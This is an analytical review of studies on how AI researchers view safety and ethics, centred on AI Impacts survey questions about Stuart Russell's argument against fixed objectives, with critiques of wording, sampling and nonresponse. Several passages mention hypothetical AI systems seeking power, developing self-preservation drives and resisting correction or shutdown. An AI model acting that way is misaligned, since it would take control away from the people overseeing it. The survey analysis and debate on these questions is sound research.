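AI ethics researchers are obvious candidates to take up safety ideas from outside the field, since they already study the harm AI can do. Roytburg and Miller tested how often the two groups work together, using their broad definition of safety. They scored each of their 6,442 papers by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

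They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. All three figures fit a network in which, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, only about 51 of the 100 would have been within one field.

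The 83.1% figure may not apply to most of the researchers, however. About 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The three percentages leave no room for their collaborations as a separate group, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. If they left these authors out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised half of the network.

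"Mixed" is also a loose label. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a single phrase can make a paper mixed. The count of 609 mixed papers is therefore a poor measure of how much work combines the two fields.

The evidence that a few people connect safety and ethics research is weaker than it looks. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of the chains included someone from the best-connected 5% of authors. (In the abstract they give a similar figure for 5% of papers, but in the results they rank authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in most co-authorship networks, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds little to this effect.

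Distances in the network show a modest gap between safety and ethics authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

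Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate conferences and propose more shared ones. The data in *Whose Safety?* suggest that this wouldn't be enough, because the two groups already share most of their venues without writing papers together. About 66% of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers in that study appeared at general machine learning and language-processing conferences.

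Researchers can also learn from people they never write with. To look for this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half on safety and half on ethics. They used a language model to score how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field without really combining the two sets of concerns, 59 tried to bridge them and 32 attacked the other field. Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to attempt a bridge and less likely to attack.

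"Disengaged" is too strong a word for most of the 95.4%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the lowest engagement score goes to any paper that never addresses the other field. A paper on a faster way to interpret a model's internals would get that score even if its author regularly read ethics research.

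## The survey question on Stuart Russell's argument, 2016 to 2024

Papers show what researchers work on and how they justify it, but seldom whether they accept Russell's case against fixed objectives. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers about a version of his argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Agreement rose a great deal between 2016 and 2022. The strongest answers were less common in 2023 than in 2022, but still much more common than in 2016. Even in 2022, only 27% of respondents thought it more valuable to work on Russell's problem than on other problems in AI.

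### The wording

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full text of the question. Respondents first read a summary in Russell's own words, from a comment he published in 2014. It briefly makes the same case as his later work. The worry is that machines will make "high-quality decisions" using a utility function (the measure by which they rank outcomes) that may not match human values, and will try to stay in existence and acquire resources.

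The passage also claims that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extremes. The result, in Russell's words, is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a city asks a machine to fit as many homes as possible onto ten plots of land and forgets to mention parks. The machine builds ten homes and no parks. If residents value the number of homes multiplied by the number of parks, this plan is worth 0 to them, while five of each would be worth 25.

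Respondents then judged whether the argument points at an important problem. They also compared the problem with the rest of AI research, rating how valuable it is to work on now and how hard it is.

The passage explains the danger of a badly specified objective, but it doesn't mention Russell's solution, which is to build machines that learn what people want and stay uncertain about their goals. A respondent could agree with every word and think the answer is to write better objectives, or to monitor machines more closely. The survey therefore measures belief in Russell's account of the problem and can't show how many researchers accept his solution.

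The question also combines claims that a researcher might want to judge separately, and other answers from the 2023 survey suggest that researchers find some of them easier to believe than others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, reports how likely about 650 respondents thought it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. This trait covers the vacuum robot that tips out its dirt, but also a machine that finds a harmless shortcut. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Many researchers may therefore have called Russell's problem important because objectives are hard to specify, while doubting that machines will seek power.

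The preprint calls Russell's problem "the alignment problem" and reports that most respondents consider it very important. The version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 calls it "a key concern with highly advanced AI" instead. The newer label is safer because respondents were judging one particular argument, and "alignment" can mean several other things.

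### The answers

AI Impacts published the full set of answers for 2022.

| Importance | | Value of working on it today | | Difficulty | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
| Moderately important | 24% | As valuable as other problems | 33% | As hard as other problems | 29% |
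| Very important | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

82% of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They were much less positive about working on it now, which 40% considered less valuable than working on other problems.

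The main source for 2023 is the journal article *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Katja Grace, its lead author, has separately given figures for how the top answers changed between 2016 and 2022.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Very important | – | 37% | 41% |
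| Much harder than other problems | 9% | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | – | 31% | 36% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | – |

The journal article shows the missing figures only as bars in a chart. Grace rounds the 21% for 2022 to 20%. Her value figures cover the top two answers, while her importance and difficulty figures cover only the top one, so the three increases aren't directly comparable. In 2022, only 8% of respondents chose "much more valuable".

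In 2016 about two thirds of respondents thought Russell's problem at least moderately important, and about a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. On one of its pages, AI Impacts cites these figures as evidence of "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That description is generous, since about two thirds of respondents thought the problem less valuable to work on than others. By 2022, the share who thought it at least as valuable had risen to 60%.

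This change doesn't seem to reflect greater openness to arguments about advanced AI in general. Respondents also assessed an argument that AI systems doing most research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In 2016, 51% gave it at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct, and in 2022 the figure was only slightly higher, at 54%.

### The fall in 2023

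The proportion who placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. Some of these researchers may have moved down only one step, since "very important" rose from 37% to 41%. Together, the two answers fell from 58% to 54%. The proportion who thought the problem harder or much harder stayed at 57%, but fewer chose "much harder". Grace and colleagues say the answers from 2022 and 2023 show the same pattern, which is fair for the majorities but leaves out the fall in the strongest answers.

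Some of these changes may be due to chance, because far fewer people answered the Russell questions than took the survey. AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. A separate question about safety research had 263 answers in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If the Russell questions had similar numbers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points on the 21% and about two on the 13%. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the eight-point fall, but it could easily explain the four-point fall in the top two answers combined, and perhaps the five-point fall in "much harder".

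A change in the sample is another possible explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole drop in the top answer's share. In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added ICLR, two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but 58% of participants had still published at NeurIPS or ICML. If that 58% had chosen the top answer as often as the 2022 respondents did, only about 2% of the other participants could have chosen it, which is hard to believe. Grace and colleagues say that the two groups held similar opinions, although the detailed comparison in their appendix covers only predictions of when AI will reach certain milestones.

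The people sampled in 2022 may also have been unusually worried. Only 73% of those who started the survey that year finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. If the people who gave up were less interested in the future of AI, the answers to later questions would overstate concern. Answers to a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task show a similar peak. The average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. But average answers to two more direct questions about extinction barely changed between 2022 and 2023, though fewer than 170 people answered each in 2022.

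Comparing 2016 with 2023 avoids relying on 2022. The share choosing the top answer on importance rose from 5% to 13%, and the share choosing "much harder" rose from 9% to 21%. These are still large changes in belief, but the rise for importance is about half the size of the one Grace reported.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026. If it repeated the Russell questions, the answers should help show whether 2022 was an unusual year or the fall in 2023 was the start of a decline.

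### Support for more safety research

The surveys also included a broader question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. AI Impacts defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
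| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The proportion of respondents who wanted more priority for safety rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 (69% in AI Impacts' summary, probably because of rounding). All of the increase was in the share who answered "much more". In 2023 the total was 70%, which is too close to the 2022 figure to count as a change.

The question covered AI safety research broadly, so the answers don't show support for Russell. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half of the respondents an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. It made no detectable difference to the answers, so respondents seem to have had a broad idea of safety research in mind with or without it.

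The baseline for these answers also changes over time. A researcher who wants 5% of the field to work on safety would answer "more" when the figure is 1% and "about the same" once it reaches 5%, without having changed their mind. The share of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences was only about 1% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023, so this effect was probably small in these surveys, but it will matter much more in later ones.

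### Who answered

In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year and whose addresses it could find. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Grace and colleagues argue that this rate is normal for a large survey of experts.

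Even with a normal response rate, a survey can mislead if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't, which is called nonresponse bias. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so the overall figure for the field depends mostly on the 85% who didn't answer. Among respondents, 54% thought Russell's problem very important or among the most important. If the figure among nonrespondents was below about 49%, then fewer than half of all researchers in the field held that view. A difference of five points between the two groups is quite possible.

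The finding that most researchers see at least a moderately important problem is much less vulnerable to non-response bias. In 2022, 82% of respondents held this view. It would be a minority view among everyone AI Impacts contacted only if fewer than about 43% of those who didn't respond held it, roughly half the share among those who did.

AI Impacts took several steps to reduce the bias in 2023. It described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. It also offered everyone $50, after finding in a small test group that the payment substantially raised the response rate. But the emails named the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, which had been widely reported, so recipients could still find out what to expect.

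Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Grace and colleagues then checked whether people in these groups gave different answers about when human-level AI would arrive and how good or bad it would be. Mostly they didn't, although women expected less extreme outcomes.

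This is useful evidence that the survey didn't go badly wrong by missing senior people or company researchers. It doesn't rule out that people worried about the subject were more likely to answer than others with the same job, sex and citation count. It also doesn't cover the Russell questions.

Grace and colleagues address the worry about motivated respondents by pointing out that only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They conclude that people with an ideological interest in the subject can't have been a large part of the sample. That seems right for the most committed, but a milder interest could matter too. The appendix counts 1,113 people who had thought about it either "a great deal" or "a lot", which suggests that the second group was about another 30% of respondents.

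The article gives conflicting evidence on whether respondents who had thought more about the issue were more worried. In one appendix table, 71% of them gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. In another table, the median answer is 5% for both groups. The tables can't both be right about the same people, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%. On a question about extinction, the median was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. If interested people were both more worried and more likely to respond, the survey would overstate concern somewhat.

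### Whether the questions lead people to an answer

In *Scientific American*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and other researchers criticised the survey, saying its questions presuppose a risk. Several questions do start from a contested assumption. For example, before asking about long-run effects, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist at some point. Researchers who think such machines will never exist had to answer as if they would.

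Grace and colleagues explain that this assumption is only for the sake of the question, and respondents were free to say that the results would be good or harmless, as many did. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The Russell questions have a different weakness. Respondents read an argument for concern by a famous computer scientist, with no argument against it, and then said whether it pointed at an important problem. Three of the five answers began with "yes". The follow-up questions were worded as if the problem were real, so respondents who had just said it wasn't still had to say how hard it was.

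People often lean towards the view a question presents, and another result from 2023 suggests that this may have happened here. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Similar majorities therefore agreed with a question that encouraged concern about AI and with one that encouraged dismissing it. The two results are compatible if respondents were thinking of the general public's fears, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but they would also fit if some people simply went along with each question.

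Leading questions may have inflated the level of agreement in every year, but they can't easily explain why it rose. The surveys used almost identical questions in 2016 and 2022, so the wording would have pushed people in the same direction both times. The share of respondents who said that Russell's problem wasn't real or wasn't important still fell from about a third in 2016 to 18% in 2022.

AI Impacts' own tests show how much wording can matter. When it asked in 2023 when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it gave respondents years and asked for probabilities instead, the 50% point was 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116.

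Another of these framing effects concerns loss of control. In 2022 some respondents were asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and they gave a median of 5%. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and they gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, or that the more specific story might seem more plausible because it is easier to imagine. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 the specific one. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. Noise is no longer a good explanation with samples that large.

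Grace and colleagues don't report a test of different wordings for the Russell questions. AI Impacts could easily run one by showing half of the respondents a short reply to Russell along with the passage, or the passage without his name, and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

The surveys' funding bears on the results in the same way as the wording. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, funded the research behind the journal article. That is a reason to look closely at the questions, which AI Impacts has published along with its anonymised data.

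### Agreement is cheaper than changing one's research

Of the survey questions, the value question comes closest to measuring whether researchers would act on Russell's argument. In 2022, 58% of respondents thought the problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% thought the problem was that important but not more valuable to work on today than other problems.

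These answers are consistent. A researcher may think that the problem concerns machines that don't exist yet, and that work on it will be more useful when they do. Most respondents also thought the problem was harder than other problems, and working on a very hard problem can be a poor use of time if nobody has a promising approach. Chan, for example, took the problem seriously enough to work on it, but judged assistance games hard to apply and not very fruitful as theory.

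The most common answer in 2022, "As valuable as other problems", also commits researchers to very little. If AI research consisted of 100 equally valuable problems, researchers who spread their efforts evenly would spend 1% of their time on this one. Researchers could all hold this view in a field that looked almost exactly like machine learning did in 2022.

Other risks seem to worry researchers more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals, the scenario closest to Russell's argument, came seventh in the survey's ranking by level of concern, just below bias in AI systems. The 30-year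 limit probably lowered its position, since some respondents would expect such a system to arrive later.

Beliefs and publications also changed at different times. Most of the recorded rise in agreement with Russell had happened by the 2022 survey, which researchers answered between June and August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Safety papers still made up about 1% of papers at the main machine learning conferences. By October 2023 the strongest form of agreement had become less common, but the share of safety papers then rose to 4% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. If growing agreement had driven the growth in papers, one would expect agreement to have kept rising while the papers were being written.

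Researchers who accept an argument may still take a long time to publish work based on it, because they need to learn a new subject and find funding. The growth in safety papers could also have come from a small group with strong views, whose answers hardly affect a survey average. But chatbots were widely used, easy to experiment on and often behaved in unintended ways, which gave researchers a practical reason to study safety that had little to do with Russell's argument. Many people could have started writing safety papers after 2022 without changing their answer to any of AI Impacts' questions.

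## Other surveys and interviews of AI researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a far larger group what worried them most about AI, and only 4% of the answers mentioned alignment or control. Both results can be right, because people can think a problem deserves attention without it being their main worry.

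### The single biggest worry

O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv since 2020. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

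| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", and they present the low figure for existential risk as a reason for the field to focus less on speculative dangers. But the question asked only for people's single biggest worry, so loss of control would have scored zero even if every respondent had ranked it second.

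The table also splits worries about very advanced AI across its last five rows. These add up to 12%, which would be the largest worry on the list if no answer fell into two of them. Worries about how people use AI are split up too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. More researchers therefore seem to worry first about how people will use AI than about what AI will do by itself. AI Impacts found a similar order in 2023, when false information came well above misaligned AI.

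In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% may still have seen considerable risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4.3%. In the *FAQ* on its own methods, AI Impacts compares the 4.3% with its 15% for 2023, and objects that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, but its point about nonresponse is fair. The UCL team excluded the completed surveys because those respondents hadn't ticked a box to consent.

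Another limit, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, is that researchers answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding.

The UCL survey also has some bearing on Russell's solution. According to the summary of the survey's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), researchers want AI to reflect human values. Russell wants this too, but so might someone who thinks developers can write those values down in advance.

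### Where risk specialists rank misalignment

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks, including misalignment. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

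Misalignment was outside the top five in both of the study's main rankings. For the severity ranking, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They considered the next five years and assumed that governments and companies would add no new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average, at 3.49, followed by concentration of power and false information.

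The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts) and power concentration (24%). Opinion was widely spread, though random picks would have given each risk only about 12.5%.

However, an average can hide a serious risk. Suppose experts give one risk an 80% chance of level 3 and a 20% chance of level 5, and another an even chance of levels 3 and 4. The second ranks higher, with an average of 3.5 against 3.4, although only the first could be catastrophic. Averaging seems to have affected the ranking of misalignment in a similar way. False information made the top five on severity and misalignment did not, although the experts' average probability of catastrophe was higher for misalignment (about 17%) than for false information (13%). With "pragmatic" precautions, the figure for misalignment fell to 9%.

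The definitions probably lowered its rank too. The category of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm that misaligned systems cause through skills such as deception or hacking, so some of Russell's concern could have been counted there. The five-year limit also favours risks that are already visible.

This was a panel of people who work on AI risk, not a sample of machine learning researchers. Experts needed two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or safety organisation, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk to qualify. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, 20% of which led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that such participants may be more worried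 than experts in general, so the 17% is weak evidence of what an ordinary author at a machine learning conference believes. The ranking is more informative because it shows that even many specialists in AI risk put other dangers first.

### Whether very capable machines are coming

Researchers who don't expect machines far more capable than today's have less reason to act on Russell's argument. Surveys usually call such machines artificial general intelligence (AGI), although researchers disagree about what the term means. The UCL survey didn't define the term, and 51% of its respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Expecting AGI seems to make this worry more common, though it is still rarely the main one.

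AAAI, the society behind the conference of the same name, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, two-thirds from academics and about a fifth from students. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This fits with the UCL result, because someone can expect AGI eventually and still think it needs new methods.

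In another question, 77% of the AAAI respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This doesn't necessarily show strong support for caution, because few people would say they preferred an unacceptable balance, and a respondent could choose that option while worrying only about privacy.

The report itself gives Russell's argument a prominent place. He was one of the 24 researchers who wrote it, and he chaired the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. The chapter repeats his case about badly specified objectives and calls current methods of alignment "extremely brittle". Since Russell helped write the chapter, it shows that a leading professional society is willing to publish his case, but not that its members accept it. In the introduction, AAAI's president, Francesca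 Rossi, writes that ethics and safety have become central themes at all major AI conferences. That is somewhat exaggerated if she means the number of papers, since safety in the narrow sense made up about 6% of them in 2025.

More recent interviews suggest that some prominent researchers now fear a different route to losing control. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do. Field and colleagues chose leading figures and interviewed them about this subject, so the proportion can't be used to estimate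 how common the view is in the field. The interviews do show that researchers can worry about advanced AI for reasons other than badly specified objectives.

### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field's survey is the most useful recent one for Russell's argument because it breaks concern about AI into separate claims. He emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, and to safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

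| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
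| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Given the third row, the 77% is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are generally overstated. A researcher can consistently hold both views, so agreeing with the statement about concern commits them to very little.

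The answers about self-preservation and switching machines off bear more directly on Russell's argument. Half of the respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and about a third thought people could always turn off a misbehaving system. His account of the danger therefore has considerable support among these researchers, but much less than the 77% agreement with the most general statement suggests.

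Field also measured how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in Russell's argument. Only 21% knew the idea fairly well or better, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the remaining 16% must have known a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, so Field is wrong to write in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it.

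Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with its premises. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with the belief that people can always turn AI off (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Familiarity therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief (the correlation squared). Its correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

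Field reports 15 correlations between three safety concepts and five beliefs, but chance could explain many of the weaker ones. Statistics in the paper's appendix imply that about 82 people answered both the questions about concepts and the questions about beliefs. With a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only four of the 15 are that large.

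The ten safety researchers may also account for part of the relationship. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so including them would produce a correlation even if familiarity made no difference among the others. Recalculating the figures without them would be a simple check. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether familiarity or worry came first, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

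### A test of whether arguments change minds

Field also ran a small experiment. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt from Russell on alignment
- an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline

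Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's the most plausible of the four texts, but none clearly changed their views. Their ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

Field's result bears on the worry that the passage in the AI Impacts question itself persuades people. It suggests that a short text by Russell doesn't change researchers' views much, though it can't rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect. People who have just given their opinion may also be reluctant to contradict themselves a few minutes later. A better test would give the texts to several hundred researchers and ask for their views only afterwards.

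### Earlier surveys and the opinions of colleagues

Two older surveys help with dates, and with the difference between what researchers believe and what they think others believe.

In September and October 2019, 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors answered a survey about how society should govern AI, a response rate of about 17%. When asked about AI safety research, 68% said it should have higher priority than it did at the time. AI Impacts found 49% on a similar question in 2016 and 68% in 2022. The wording and samples differed, so the exact match between 2019 and 2022 is partly luck. But if the three results are comparable, researchers had already changed their minds by 2019, when safety made up less than 1% of papers at the main machine learning conferences. That was three years before ChatGPT, so chatbots are unlikely to explain the change.

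*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues, reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of people who work on natural language processing. It ran in May and June 2022 and drew 480 responses. Of these, 327 came from its target group of people with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of that group. About 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

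The Metasurvey is unusual because respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. Only 17% agreed with a statement that, roughly, scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents guessed that 47% would. An ordinary survey would not have shown that researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues held this view.

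Such a gap can arise when people who hold a view are more vocal than those who don't. A researcher who privately doubts the view hears it in talks and on social media, concludes that most colleagues hold it, and keeps quiet, which misleads others in turn. But people also tend to guess closer to 50% when they are unsure, so they will tend to overestimate the popularity of a belief that only 17% hold, even if it has no vocal supporters. The gaps are most convincing when the guesses fall on the wrong side of 50%, or when the gaps differ between similar questions.

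The Metasurvey had no question on fixed objectives, but its design would suit one well. If many researchers accepted Russell's argument but expected colleagues to dismiss it, their average guess at the level of agreement would be too low. If researchers mostly mentioned safety because they thought it was expected of them, the guess would be too high. Adding one question to the AI Impacts survey would help tell these situations apart.

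### Why some researchers reject the argument

Surveys can show how many researchers disagree with Russell, but they seldom show why. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented them with standard arguments about AI risk, including the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023), by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates, reports that participants were split on whether this argument was valid.

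The most common reason for rejecting it was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others said that companies would test systems and catch faults before release. Both replies assume that the faults will show up in time. This is reasonable for a vacuum robot that tips out its dirt, since the owner would soon notice. But Russell is concerned with systems capable enough to resist correction, and for those the disagreement is about whether testing can keep up with their abilities.

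Some participants thought designers wouldn't choose an objective with dangerous consequences, which denies Russell's central premise. Others pointed out that humans are badly aligned with each other too, and that society copes. Governments and companies often pursue goals that harm people, but laws and rivals limit the damage. The comparison is much less comforting if the machines are more capable than the people and institutions meant to restrain them. Others replied that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Most technology doesn't have to be, but whether this holds for alignment depends on how much harm a small error in a very capable system's objective could do.

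These reasons matter because researchers who give the same survey answer may disagree about much else. For example, two researchers might both answer that Russell's problem isn't important. One believes that AGI is a century away and would change their mind if progress sped up. The other expects AGI within ten years but trusts developers to test it properly, and would change their mind after a serious failure of testing.

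Some interview answers also don't fit the survey categories. A researcher who says that normal development will solve the problem may have RLHF in mind. That person rejects Russell's warning but relies on a form of preference learning to make it unnecessary, so they would count against Russell in a survey of beliefs but in his favour in a count of techniques. Shermohammed and Gates caution that this group of answers was very mixed, so it isn't possible to say how many participants meant RLHF.

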